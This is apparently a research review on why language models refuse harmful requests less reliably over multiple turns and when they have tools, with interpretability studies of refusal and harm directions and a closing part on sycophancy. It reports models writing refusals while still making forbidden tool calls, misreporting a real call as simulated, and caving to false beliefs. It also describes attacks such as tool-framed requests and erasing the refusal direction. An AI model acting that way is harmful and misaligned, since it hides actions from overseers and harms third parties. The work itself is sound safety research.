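To isolate the effect of turns, researchers would give a model the same text as one message and as a conversation. One version of the single message merges only the user's messages. This removes the model's earlier replies, so it tests the effect of the turns and those replies together. A second version pastes in the entire transcript, which keeps the words the same and changes only how the chat template divides them. Comparing both versions with the real conversation would show how much of any refusal gap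 comes from the replies and how much from the template.

Several safety studies have merged the user's messages into one, with mixed results. *Speak Out of Turn* (2024) found that answers were clearly less harmful when the questions came in one message. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues, 2024) found a much smaller difference with disguised harmful requests, which succeeded 21.0% of the time as one message and 24.1% over several turns. Although these averages were similar, the requests that succeeded often differed. For Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful requests worked only over several turns and 8.3% only as a single message, so a developer who tested only single messages would have missed many of the failures.

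*DailySafe* (2026), the most recent comparison, found almost no average difference between presenting a conversation in one request and over several turns. It tests whether models notice everyday dangers in conversations that include images. Combining the user's messages and images into one request lowered the benchmark's two main scores by an average of 1.2 and 2.1 points across 16 models, so the models did slightly better over several turns. The effect varied by model, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash losing 9.4 points on one score and Gemini 3.5 Flash gaining 6.5. Only the multi-turn version gave the models a chance to step in earlier, so the two versions weren't fully equivalent.

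Multi-turn conversations can even make models more helpful. In *Useless but Safe?* (2026), users explained their harmless intentions over several turns, and 13 of 14 models were at least as helpful as when they received a clear request in a single turn. GPT-OSS-120B's helpfulness score was 52.5% over several turns and 25.2% in one. The extra helpfulness came with a loss of safety that varied widely between models. Claude models lost the least, while Qwen-3 and OLMo-3 models lost more.

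*KnowMT-Bench* (2025) made the stricter comparison by putting the whole history into one prompt, but it measured factual accuracy instead of refusal. Models gave more concise but less accurate answers with the single prompt than with separate turns, where they were more cautious and wordy. The template's division into turns therefore affected the answers even when the earlier text stayed the same. For safety, the closest evidence is Liu and colleagues' experiment with reckless advice, where moving the same words from documents to the assistant's past answers changed the results for some models but not others.

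## Harmful requests when tools are available

A model with tools can respond to a harmful request in words, through a tool call, or both. Suppose the user asks for the fraudulent bank letter and tells the model to email it to the pensioner. The model can refuse in words by writing "I can't help with this", and it can withhold the action by never calling the email function. Models usually do both or neither, but a model can write the refusal and still send the email, or leave the email unsent without refusing in words.

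The model can apologize and send the email anyway, in which case the pensioner gets the letter and only the user sees the apology. It can also write the whole letter in its reply without sending it, perhaps because it doesn't have her address. The user can then send it himself. An evaluation based only on the model's text would count the first response as safe, and one based only on its tool calls would count the second as safe.

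### From chat to a web browser

*Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau et al., 2025) compares how models respond to harmful requests in chat and when they control a web browser. The researchers assembled 100 harmful browser tasks, each with a chat version that they kept as similar as they could. For example, a chat request to write blackmail became a browser request to write it and send it to a given address. In 47 tasks, the agent has to write something harmful and spread it, usually by email or on social media. In the other 53, the harm comes from what the agent does on a website, such as repeatedly trying to log in to someone else's account.

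GPT-4o attempted 12% of the harmful tasks in chat and 74% in the browser. In the browser, GPT-4 Turbo attempted 67%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 22%, and Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B about 10% each. These are 2024 models, so the rates are mainly of historical interest, but two control tests are still informative.

In one test, the researchers gave the models the browser wording of the tasks along with dummy functions for actions such as sending email, and the models were about as safe as in chat. In the other, they put a web page of about 25,000 tokens before each chat request, and only Gemini 1.5 Pro became clearly less safe. So neither the new wording with tools nor the added length explains GPT-4o's jump by itself. The full browser agent also had instructions for operating the browser, a description of the current page, a history of its actions and many steps to act in. Kumar and colleagues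 suspect that developers had trained these models to refuse when functions were available, but not in full agent settings.

The repeated steps may have mattered a lot. When asked to create a TikTok account with false details, o1-mini refused three times, started to fill in a fake name, and then refused twice more. The agent software evidently kept running after each refusal. If an agent refused 87% of the time at each step, independently of the other steps, it would act at least once in 75% of ten-step runs (1 − 0.87^10 ≈ 0.75). Real steps aren't independent, and a single click doesn't complete a fraud, but software that continues after a refusal can undo much of the refusal's benefit.

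Other agents of the time showed similar drops in refusals. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a web agent that failed to refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks, all of which the same model refused when it wasn't running as an agent.

### Refusing in text while making a forbidden call

AgentHarm scores refusals and completed steps separately, so its results don't show how often both occur in the same run. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) measured this in *Mind the GAP*, which tested six leading models in February 2026 across six regulated domains, including pharmaceuticals, finance and law. Each domain had four or five simulated tools that returned sensitive data to anyone who asked. Seven scenarios per domain sought data or actions that the rules forbade, and most used a jailbreak.

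The researchers ran every scenario under three system prompts. The neutral prompt told the model to use the available tools to help. The safety prompt added an instruction to check that an action was authorized before calling any tool, and to explain why if it could not comply. The third prompt encouraged the model to call tools proactively. Fixed rules determined whether each call was forbidden, so the main score didn't depend on another model's judgment. The table shows the share of runs with no forbidden call:

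| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety prompt | Tool-encouraging prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

Even with the safety prompt, models refused in text and made a forbidden call in 219 runs, about 5% of the total. All six models did this at least occasionally. GPT-5.2 was by far the worst under the tool-encouraging prompt, where 211 of its 266 text refusals (79%) came with a forbidden call that a monitor reading only the text would have missed. Claude made a forbidden call in 7% of its text refusals.

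Some of these cases are less contradictory than they sound, because Cartagena and Teixeira scored the text of the final message, after all the tool calls. A model could therefore look up a patient's record and then decline to share it. The lookup would still be forbidden, but the user would not receive the record. Declining after the tool call does not protect the pensioner in the bank letter case, because the email has already been sent.

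Other failures are harder to excuse. GPT-5.2 sometimes blanked out Social Security numbers in its reply while passing the real numbers to a tool. In another run, Claude recognized a jailbreak and resolved not to help bypass security, but then decided to "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission" and requested four sets of live credentials. The researchers suggest that models choose words and tool calls through partly separate processes, and that safety training has mostly shaped the words, though they acknowledge that behavior alone can't establish this.

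Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's lead comes mainly from avoiding tools. Under the neutral prompt, Claude made no tool calls in 74% of runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. Among runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. But a safe agent should decline a harmful request before making any call, so leaving out the runs without calls removes the best responses. The score on harmless control tasks doesn't show whether Claude avoids tools there too, because it counts only forbidden calls, and a model that did nothing would pass.

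The experiment has no version without tools, so it can't show how much refusal falls when tools become available. It does show that a model's refusal in text is poor evidence that it didn't take the action.

### Requests phrased as tool operations

*Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, reports a refusal gap for 1,040 matched pairs of prompts in 13 categories of harm. One prompt in each pair states the harmful request directly, and the other expresses the same aim as a series of tool operations. The refusal rates, with the models primed to act as agents, were:

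| Model | Direct request | Tool operations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.2% | 45.0% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 76.9% | 46.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 69.9% |

Models complied with more than half of the tool-phrased requests for harms such as fraud and discrimination, but still refused most of those for hate speech. The bank letter shows why fraud might be more affected. The tool calls look up a customer's contact details, fill in a notice about a new account and send it, all of which bank employees do every day. The letter is fraudulent because the sender isn't the bank and the user controls the account, but neither fact has to appear in any of the calls. Hate speech is harder to break up in this way because a function that publishes a post needs the text of the post, so the call still includes the hateful words.

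As with Fu and colleagues' fragmented requests, each piece looks harmless by itself. This complicates the comparison, because a request phrased as tool operations may give the model less evidence of fraud. A separate model judged 98.9% of the expanded pairs to be equivalent in meaning, but that judge could read both versions together, while the model being tested sees only one. Two prompts with the same aim can still differ in how clearly they reveal it. Harmless twins would help here, since some of the extra compliance is reasonable if a real branch manager could just as easily request the same operations.

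### Separating the wording from the tools

The three studies only partly separate the effects of wording and tool access. Kumar and colleagues changed both in their test with dummy functions and found little effect, which suggests that neither mattered much for those models outside the full browser agent. Cartagena and Teixeira kept the tools constant and wrote each request two ways, either naming the tools to call or describing only the goal. The difference was significant only for GPT-5.2, which avoided forbidden calls about 10 percentage points less often when the request named the tools. Naming a tool is a much smaller change than turning a request into a series of operations, so wording could still explain much of the gap in the tool-framing study.

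Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, came closer to a comparison of chat and tool use, but ran into the same problem. They tested five open models on harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. The chat prompts never mentioned tools, while the tool prompts named specific ones, so wording and access changed together, as the researchers acknowledge. The results for ordinary tool prompts, without added pressure to comply, were:

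| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe calls, all requests | Unsafe calls, requests refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 54.4% | 51.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 17.2% | 13.2% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 11.2% | 9.8% |

The last column shows that many chat refusals didn't carry over to the tool call. It doesn't count changes in the other direction, where a model complied in chat but made no unsafe call, and there must have been many of these. Command R failed to refuse a third of the harmful requests in chat but called a tool on only 11% of them. Every one of those calls was unsafe, so its low rate of unsafe calls doesn't show that it was careful. A run with no tool call also counted as safe even if the model wrote something harmful in its reply, so the difference between the first two columns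 doesn't measure a refusal gap.

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, kept the prompts and rules identical and changed only whether the model could act. The user asked for a bank transfer, and the rules set a limit of $1,000 and banned splitting larger sums. Llama 3.1 70B never broke the rules in text. With a transfer tool, it broke them in 12% to 85% of runs, depending on the type of scenario. In one case, it refused a $2,000 transfer in chat but made two transfers of $1,000 when it had the tool. This is good evidence that tool access can change a model's behavior even when the prompt stays the same, but the tasks were ordinary transfers subject to rules. Declining was also easier in chat, where the model could not make the transfer.

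For harmful requests, the most careful comparison is Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*. They gave 11 models the same harmful requests, each with an image, with and without tools for examining the image. The tools could zoom in, read text, label objects and run code. Every model failed to refuse more often with tools on all three benchmarks. The table gives the average share of harmful requests that five of the newer models did not refuse:

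| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 16.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 25.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.1% | 31.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 30.6% | 41.0% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 38.7% | 51.3% |

The user's words were the same in both conditions, so they can't explain the difference. The researchers also tested the five proprietary models with and without tools under two styles of system prompt. Tools increased failures by 3.8 points with a short prompt and 4.2 points with a more structured one, while the prompt style changed failures by at most 0.5 points. The content of the tools' output didn't seem to matter much either. Replacing the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original image left the failure rate almost unchanged, at about 34%.

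These results suggest that tools weaken refusal a little in frontier models from the first half of 2026, and considerably more in some open models. The effect may be larger in finished products. Gemini 3 Flash failed to refuse 33.1% of the requests in its ordinary mode and 48.2% in Google's tool-using mode, although the two modes may differ in other ways.

Takehi and colleagues think that models fail to refuse because tool output pushes the original request further back in the context. Among requests that a model had refused when tools were unavailable, failures to refuse were close to zero when it called no tools and rose with the number of calls. This pattern is weak evidence by itself, because a model that decides to refuse at once has no reason to call a tool. Stronger support comes from a further experiment, in which every model tested refused more often when the researchers repeated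 the request and image just before the final answer.

The image tools can't harm anyone and the models still answered in words, so the study is closer to asking a model to write the bank letter than to send it. It doesn't test whether a model would refuse to take a harmful action. The study also had no harmless versions of the requests for comparison, so the models may have become more willing to answer everything. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) uses AgentHarm's harmful actions and separates the effects of agent-style wording, visible tools and the instruction to use them.

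### How much system prompts help

A developer can change a system prompt in minutes, without retraining the model. In *Mind the GAP*, the safety prompt raised the average share of runs without a forbidden tool call from 36% to 65%. Gupta and colleagues found that explicit safety reminders helped all five of their models, but by very different amounts. For requests refused in chat, the rate of unsafe tool calls fell from 25% to 3% for Gemma, 37% to 11% for Llama, 63% to 39% for Qwen, and 25% to 23% for Mistral.

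Encouraging tool use had less predictable effects. It made five of the six models in *Mind the GAP* less safe, but the sixth, DeepSeek, made about half as many calls as under the neutral prompt and so broke fewer rules. Among runs in which DeepSeek called at least one tool, its score changed much less, from 14% to 22%. The position of an instruction also matters. *Same Payload, Different Channel* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) found that models treat text in a tool's description more like an instruction and text in its results more like data.

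These gains don't show how much legitimate work the safety prompts would prevent. The experiments were also short, with one user request each. Instructions in a system prompt tend to lose influence as a conversation gets longer, so a safety reminder may work less well after many tool calls.

Software outside the model can block forbidden calls regardless of the prompt. When Cartagena and Teixeira turned on such a system under the neutral prompt, the share of runs in which a forbidden call led to personal data in the reply fell by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, as expected, since they learned about the block only after a call failed.

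Newer models have improved at refusing harmful agent tasks. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious cybersecurity requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but it also refuses more legitimate ones.

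## What tool access changes inside the model

If a model refuses to write a fraudulent bank letter in chat but sends one when it has an email tool, there are two possible explanations. The tool definitions and agent instructions may keep the model from detecting the fraud, or it may detect the fraud and send the email anyway. In the first case, training would have to teach the model to detect fraud in unfamiliar formats. In the second, training would have to make detecting fraud affect whether the model calls the tool.

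Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, studied requests to misuse phone apps, for example to send scam messages or threats. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, an open model built to operate phones, called 68.8% of these requests harmful when the researchers asked it to judge them, but it refused none when given them as tasks. Neurons related to safety were also much less active when the same requests came as tasks.

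This supports the second explanation, but a direct question about harm may prompt a judgment that the model wouldn't otherwise make. GUI-Owl had also had extra training on phone tasks, which may have removed refusals that the original model had. Researchers can avoid prompting the judgment by examining a model's activations while it handles the request.

### The refusal direction

At each layer, a model represents each token as a vector of numbers, its activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, recorded these vectors for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted one average from the other:

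r = (1/|H|) Σ_{t∈H} x(t) − (1/|B|) Σ_{t∈B} x(t).

H is the set of harmful instructions, B is the set of harmless ones, and x(t) is the activation vector for instruction t at a given layer and token position. If the vectors had only two numbers, with averages of (5, 2) for harmful instructions and (1, 2) for harmless ones, r would be (4, 0), because the averages differ only in the first number. A new request's *projection* is the dot product of its activation vector with r̂, which is r scaled to length 1. A request at (4, 7) has a projection of 4, which is closer to the harmful average's projection of 5 than to the harmless average's projection of 1.

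Each combination of a layer and a template token after the instruction gives a candidate vector. Arditi and colleagues chose the one that best controlled refusal while changing the model's other behavior as little as possible. This vector is the *refusal direction*. They tested it in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Erasing it, by replacing every activation x with x − r̂(r̂·x), where r̂ is the unit vector in that direction, led the models to comply with harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, with the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

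Models usually refuse harmful instructions but not harmless ones, so the average difference in activations between the two sets mixes harmfulness with refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by examining harmful requests that models accepted. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations for these requests resembled those for other harmful requests, but at the last token of the whole prompt they resembled those for other accepted requests.

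Zhao and colleagues also asked models whether a harmless instruction could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to yes, while pushing them along the refusal direction generally didn't. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left much of the harmfulness signal in place, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply, even in ordinary chat.

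The separation may be sharper in some models. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that, in a multilingual model, the change in activations that accompanies refusal was almost perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer.

### Adding tools one step at a time

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, by Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, looks for this separation in models with tools. The researchers gave eight open models the harmful tasks from AgentHarm and changed the surrounding prompt in steps:

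- **Plain chat.** The model has a standard system prompt and an instruction to answer in plain English.
- **Agent wording.** The system prompt describes an autonomous assistant that acts through tools, but the model has no tools.
- **Visible tools.** The context also defines the tools for the task and seven general ones, such as a function that sends email. The model still has to answer in English.
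- **Instruction to act.** The prompt tells the model to carry out the request with the tools.

They used three wordings of each instruction and averaged the results, which give these refusal rates:

| Model | Plain chat | Agent wording | Visible tools | Instruction to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 74.4% | 53.7% |
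| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 79.1% | 67.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 82.6% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 85.0% | 78.0% |

Agent wording by itself changed refusal rates little, though they rose slightly in six of the eight models. Making tools visible lowered refusal in all eight, and the instruction to act lowered it further, for a total drop of 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. In the bank letter example, some refusals disappear when the email tool is merely present, and more disappear when the user asks the model to send the letter.

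When tools were visible, the system prompt told the model to use them and the user's message asked for English, so the instructions partly conflicted. After the researchers removed the instruction to call tools, visible tools still lowered refusal by 6 to 39 points compared with plain chat.

The size of these drops is uncertain because the scoring changed along with the prompt. In the two conditions without tools, a separate model judged whether the reply was a refusal. Once tools were added, which is where the first large drop appears, the researchers instead checked whether the model called the harmful functions. The last two columns share a scoring method, but an instruction to answer in English could lead a model not to call a function for reasons other than caution.

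Plain chat may also exaggerate how selective the models were. AgentHarm's tasks ask for actions, so a model without tools has reason to decline even the harmless ones. The researchers didn't count replies that cited only a lack of tools as refusals, but the other categories in their appendix still add up to refusal rates of 23% to 61% for harmless tasks in plain chat. Part of the drop could therefore come from models making fewer unwarranted refusals once they had tools.

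The main experiment covered only one exchange per task. When the researchers let each task run over several turns, refusal rates changed by 6 percentage points on average, in no consistent direction. The main exception was Llama-3.1-8B, whose refusal rate rose from 7.5% to 31.6%.

### Harm remains readable

Rodríguez and colleagues took the model's activations at the last token before the answer and subtracted the average for harmless tasks from the average for harmful ones. They did this separately for chat and tool prompts, and they call the result the harm direction. To test it, they measured how often a random harmful task had a higher projection onto this direction than a random harmless one. This measure, AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

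With tools, the AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.92 across the eight models. Directions computed from chat prompts worked about as well on the tool prompts, at 0.76 to 0.91. In chat, the range was 0.81 to 0.95, so tools weakened the signal but left most of it.

According to Zhao and colleagues, activations at the end of the prompt mainly reflect whether the model will refuse, so this signal could reflect refusal instead of harm. The results for Llama-3.1-8B make that unlikely. Its activations separated harmful tasks from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.89, even though it refused less than 10% of the harmful tasks when told to act. However, this doesn't show that the model uses the signal.

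The harm directions for chat and tools were related but different. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.22 to 0.71. Two directions from different tasks in the same mode had similarities of at least 0.94, so chance can't explain the difference between chat and tools. But the similarity didn't predict how much a model's refusal would fall. It was 0.22 for both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B, while refusal fell by 84 points in Llama and 27 in Gemma.

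The researchers then tested whether the two modes rely on the same neurons. For each neuron in four late layers, they measured how much more it contributed to a shared harm direction on harmful tasks than on harmless ones. They did this separately for each mode and ranked the neurons by

q = |s_tool| − |s_chat|,

where s_tool and s_chat are the differences in contribution for the two modes. The neurons at the top of the ranking matter more with tools, and those at the bottom matter more in chat. The researchers "removed" a set of neurons by fixing their activity at its average for harmless tasks, and then measured how far the harm signal in the final layer fell.

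Seven of the eight models are dense, meaning they use the whole network for every token. In all seven, removing 800 or more tool neurons weakened the harm signal in tool prompts more than removing the same number of chat neurons did. In chat, removing the chat neurons weakened the signal more. Removing comparable random neurons also had less effect. The models therefore seem to compute the harm signal with partly different neurons in tool prompts and in chat.

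The pattern wasn't consistent for attention heads, or for gpt-oss-20b, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The test also measured the harm signal rather than refusals, so it doesn't show that these neurons determine whether a model refuses.

### A higher threshold for refusal

Comparing tasks with the same projection in the two modes gives the most direct evidence that the link between harm and refusal is weaker with tools. In chat, models refused most harmful tasks whether the projection was low or high, but with tools they mostly complied below a certain level and refused above it. Among the third of tasks with the lowest projections, refusal was 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools than in chat. The gap generally shrank at higher projections. Such a model might refuse to write even a mildly suspicious bank letter in chat but, with tools, refuse to email one only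 if it was blatantly fraudulent.

Adding tools also lowered the projection itself for at least 81% of tasks in each dense model. This drop can't explain the whole loss, since refusal differed even where the projections matched. The shift along the harm direction was fairly typical in size, falling between the 26th and 60th percentiles of shifts along 400 random directions in each model. The effect therefore wasn't specific to harm, and adding tools evidently changes the activations in many ways at once.

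A smaller experiment kept the system prompt the same in chat and with tools. In 250 scenarios, a user asked the model to send someone private information about a third party, which the system prompt forbade. Llama-3.1-8B refused 99.6% of these requests in chat and 0.4% with tools. Gemma-4-31B's refusal rate fell only from 81.6% to 70.8%, and the small drop for gpt-oss-20b wasn't statistically significant.

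The AUROC with tools was at least 0.96 for every model, but the direction may have captured the wording of the requests rather than recognition of the privacy violation. The harmless requests included an explicit statement that the message would contain no private information.

Refusal was also less robust when the model had tools. It generally broke under weaker changes to the activations and after fewer steps of an automated attack on the prompt.

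### Requests refused in chat but carried out with tools

Gupta and colleagues studied requests that models had refused in chat. Their 2,304 prompts present each request in three matched versions: in chat, with tools, and with tools plus pressure to comply, such as a user's claim to have override access. Half of the requests are harmful. Twenty fixed rules determine whether a tool call is unsafe. Requesting protected health information breaks a rule, for example, as does filling in a required approval field with "skip_approval". The rules flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs, so false alarms probably account for little of the result.

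The main measure, *conditioned divergence*, is the share of requests refused in chat that lead to an unsafe call in tool mode m:

D_m = |{t ∈ R : unsafe_m(t)}| / |R|.

R is the set of harmful triples t whose chat version the model refused. Qwen3-14B had the highest rate. About 150 of the 289 requests it refused in chat (51.9%) led to an unsafe call. The rate doesn't change simply because a model refuses more or less often in chat.

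Added pressure raised the figure to 65.7% for Qwen and from 28.7% to 34.7% for Mistral. It made no difference for Llama or Command R and slightly lowered the figure for Gemma, so most of the failures don't depend on pressure.

In some runs, the model refused a request but made the tool call for it in the same reply. A user asked Gemma 3 27B to pull a patient's full record quietly, without an access request. Gemma wrote that it couldn't, but called the function anyway, with protected health information included. In another run, it said it had only simulated a call for a privileged legal file, but the log contained the call. Gemma may have meant this call as an illustration, but software that runs every call it receives would have retrieved the file.

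### Restoring the missing signal

To look for the cause, Gupta and colleagues took each model's average activation on harmful chat prompts and subtracted its average on harmless ones. They call the result the refusal direction, though Rodríguez and colleagues call the same kind of difference the harm direction. Gupta and colleagues used the layer where activations on the two sets of prompts differed most, while Arditi and colleagues had selected their direction by its effect on behavior.

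This direction did not always control refusal, even in chat. Erasing it lowered refusal from 68% to 33% in Command R, and by smaller amounts in Mistral and Llama. But erasing it raised refusal from 78% to 94% in Qwen, and an adjusted version raised refusal from 66% to 100% in Gemma. Arditi and colleagues also test whether erasing the direction barely changes the model's output on harmless requests, and only Command R's direction passed. The direction is therefore a rough stand-in for refusal in most of these models.

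The average projection was lower with tools than in chat in four of the five models, and about the same in Llama. In all five, a lower projection predicted an unsafe call, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.86. The researchers then tested whether restoring the signal would restore safe behavior. In each tool run, they replaced the activation h with

h + (p_chat − p_tool) r̂,

where p_chat and p_tool are the projections for the matched chat and tool prompts. This raises the signal to its chat level and leaves the rest of the activation alone. The middle columns give shares of the original unsafe calls:

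| Model | Unsafe calls undone | By making a safe call | By making no call | Remaining calls that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 90% | 3% | 87% | 80% |
| Command R 7B | 34% | 6% | 29% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24% | 9% | 15% | 89% |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 6% | 13% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13% | 3% | 9% | 96% |

Restoring the signal mostly made models stop using tools rather than use them safely. Gemma's 90% is less impressive than it looks because Gemma originally made unsafe calls on only 13% of the prompts. Llama's low figure is unsurprising because its signal had hardly fallen.

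Adding more of the direction didn't solve the problem. The strongest dose that left Qwen's output coherent cut unsafe calls from 54% to 24% of harmful prompts, but it also cut tool use on harmless prompts from 66% to 48%. In Mistral and Llama, a dose that removed nearly all unsafe calls also removed about nine in ten harmless ones. Weaker doses sometimes gave a better tradeoff, and one lowered Mistral's unsafe calls from 27% to 17% without reducing its harmless tool use.

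### A default toward calling tools

An experiment on ordinary coding tasks suggests why these interventions mostly turn tool use on or off. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026), Gong, Han and colleagues built pairs of prompts that differed in one verb. Qwen3-8B called a tool when asked to "write" a function and replied in text when asked to "discuss" it.

The instructions, tool definitions and format template around the request gave the model a strong default toward calling a tool. When the request used a neutral verb, the probability of a call was 85%. A verb like "discuss" lowered it to 0.4%, mainly by activating internal features that suppress the default. Disabling five of these features raised the call rate on "discuss" prompts to 25.5%.

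The average difference between the two kinds of prompt gave a vector that controls whether the model calls a tool. Adding the vector induced calls and subtracting it prevented them, including calls to email and web search. It was less reliable in the middle of longer agent tasks, with 5,000 to 16,000 tokens of context. In those tasks, subtracting it stopped 37% of calls, and adding it induced calls in 70% of the cases where the model would have replied in text. A similar mechanism appeared in seven models from three families.

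If refusing a harmful task also requires suppressing this default, a refusal signal strong enough for chat might be too weak once tools are present. That would fit the drop in refusal when tools are merely visible, and would also explain why a stronger refusal signal blocks harmless calls along with harmful ones. Gong and colleagues did not test harmful requests, so this is still a hypothesis.

A third study of harmful requests suggests that the connection between refusing and calling a tool varies widely between models. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters a tool for fetching web pages. In 33.6% of the calls made for harmful requests, the model also wrote a refusal. They computed a refusal direction without the tool, by comparing refusals with compliant answers, and then added it when the tool was available.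 Compared with adding a random direction, this lowered the call rate by 71 points in Mistral-Nemo-12B and 6 in Llama-3.1-8B, but raised it by 12 in Qwen2.5-7B. Three models showed almost no effect, but either they rarely called the tool anyway or the random direction had already pushed their call rates close to an extreme.

As in the coding experiment, the requested action mattered more than the subject. Replacing the harmful action with a neutral one changed the call rate by 19 points on average, while replacing the harmful subject changed it by 8. Fetching a page does no damage by itself, so these calls are less serious than sending the bank letter. In a small test, training on plain-text refusals reduced harmful calls in some of the models.

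### How far the two main studies agree

The two main studies reached different results that can both be true. Rodríguez and colleagues found that harm was still readable when the model had tools, while Gupta and colleagues found that a signal computed in much the same way became weaker. AUROC depends only on whether harmful tasks score higher than harmless ones, so it stays the same if tools lower every score equally. Gupta and colleagues measured the average level, which would fall in that case. Since Rodríguez and colleagues found comparable shifts along random directions, part of the weakening may have little to do with refusal.

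The studies also have one model in common, Llama 3.1 70B, and the similarity between its chat and tool directions was 0.26 in one study and 0.21 in the other. Restoring the chat signal undid only 13% of the unsafe calls, which is consistent with the model representing harm very differently when it has tools.

Both sets of results favor the second explanation for the emailed bank letter, in which the model has information about the harm but that information leads to refusal less reliably. Neither study found a single internal mechanism that makes tool use safe. *HARC* (2026) proposes a fine-tuning method that ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together, intended to make models more robust to prompt attacks.

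The evidence comes from open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, because this work requires access to the weights. The much smaller behavioral gaps in some frontier models could have other causes. The researchers also turned reasoning off where they could, and a model that reasons before acting has another chance to connect the harm with a refusal.

Both studies used different prompts in different modes, and even Rodríguez and colleagues, who kept each task's wording, changed the instructions around it. Some of the internal differences may therefore be responses to wording. Rodríguez and colleagues also examined only finished models, so they can't tell whether the weaker link comes from pretraining, safety training or training in tool use.

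## Honesty in long and tool-using contexts

Safety fine-tuning is meant to make models honest as well as harmless. A model is *honest* when it says what it believes, and *accurate* when what it says is true. For example, a model is honest but inaccurate if it believes and repeats the false claim that banks sometimes ask customers to move their savings. It is dishonest if it knows the claim is false but agrees with a user who believes it.

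*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty from accuracy by giving a model an incentive to lie about a fact, then asking about the same fact three times without the incentive. An answer given under the incentive counts as a lie if it contradicts the answers given without it. Larger models were more accurate on this test but not more honest.

Short question-and-answer data give a model little practice at three skills that longer work requires: keeping a correct answer under pushback, admitting when a long document lacks the answer, and reporting tool failures. Suppose the pensioner asks a model whether her bank would ever tell her to move her savings. The model says no, and she replies that the man on the phone was polite and knew her address. The model has to maintain its answer for as long as she argues. If she then pastes in the bank's 40,000-token terms and asks about refunds for fraud,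 the model has to tell her if the terms don't cover them. If a bank employee asks an agent to email a warning to 200 customers and the email tool fails for 30 of them, the agent has to report the 30 failures.

### Holding a correct answer under pushback

Researchers call it *sycophancy* when a model sides with the user against the truth. An early multi-turn test called SYCON-Bench, from *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), has 500 conversations of five turns each. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, extended the pressure to 25 turns and had another model play the user. The simulated user believed something false, never conceded, and wrote a new objection to each reply. Half of the 200 opening questions assumed a false fact, such as that stoplights detect cars by weight, and half assumed a stereotype. A model "collapsed" when it stated the false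 belief as a general truth in its own voice. The table shows the share of questions on which each model had collapsed:

| Model | False facts, by turn 5 | False facts, by turn 25 | Stereotypes, by turn 5 | Stereotypes, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

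The false-fact columns include the 2% to 8% of questions on which a model didn't give the correct answer even at first.

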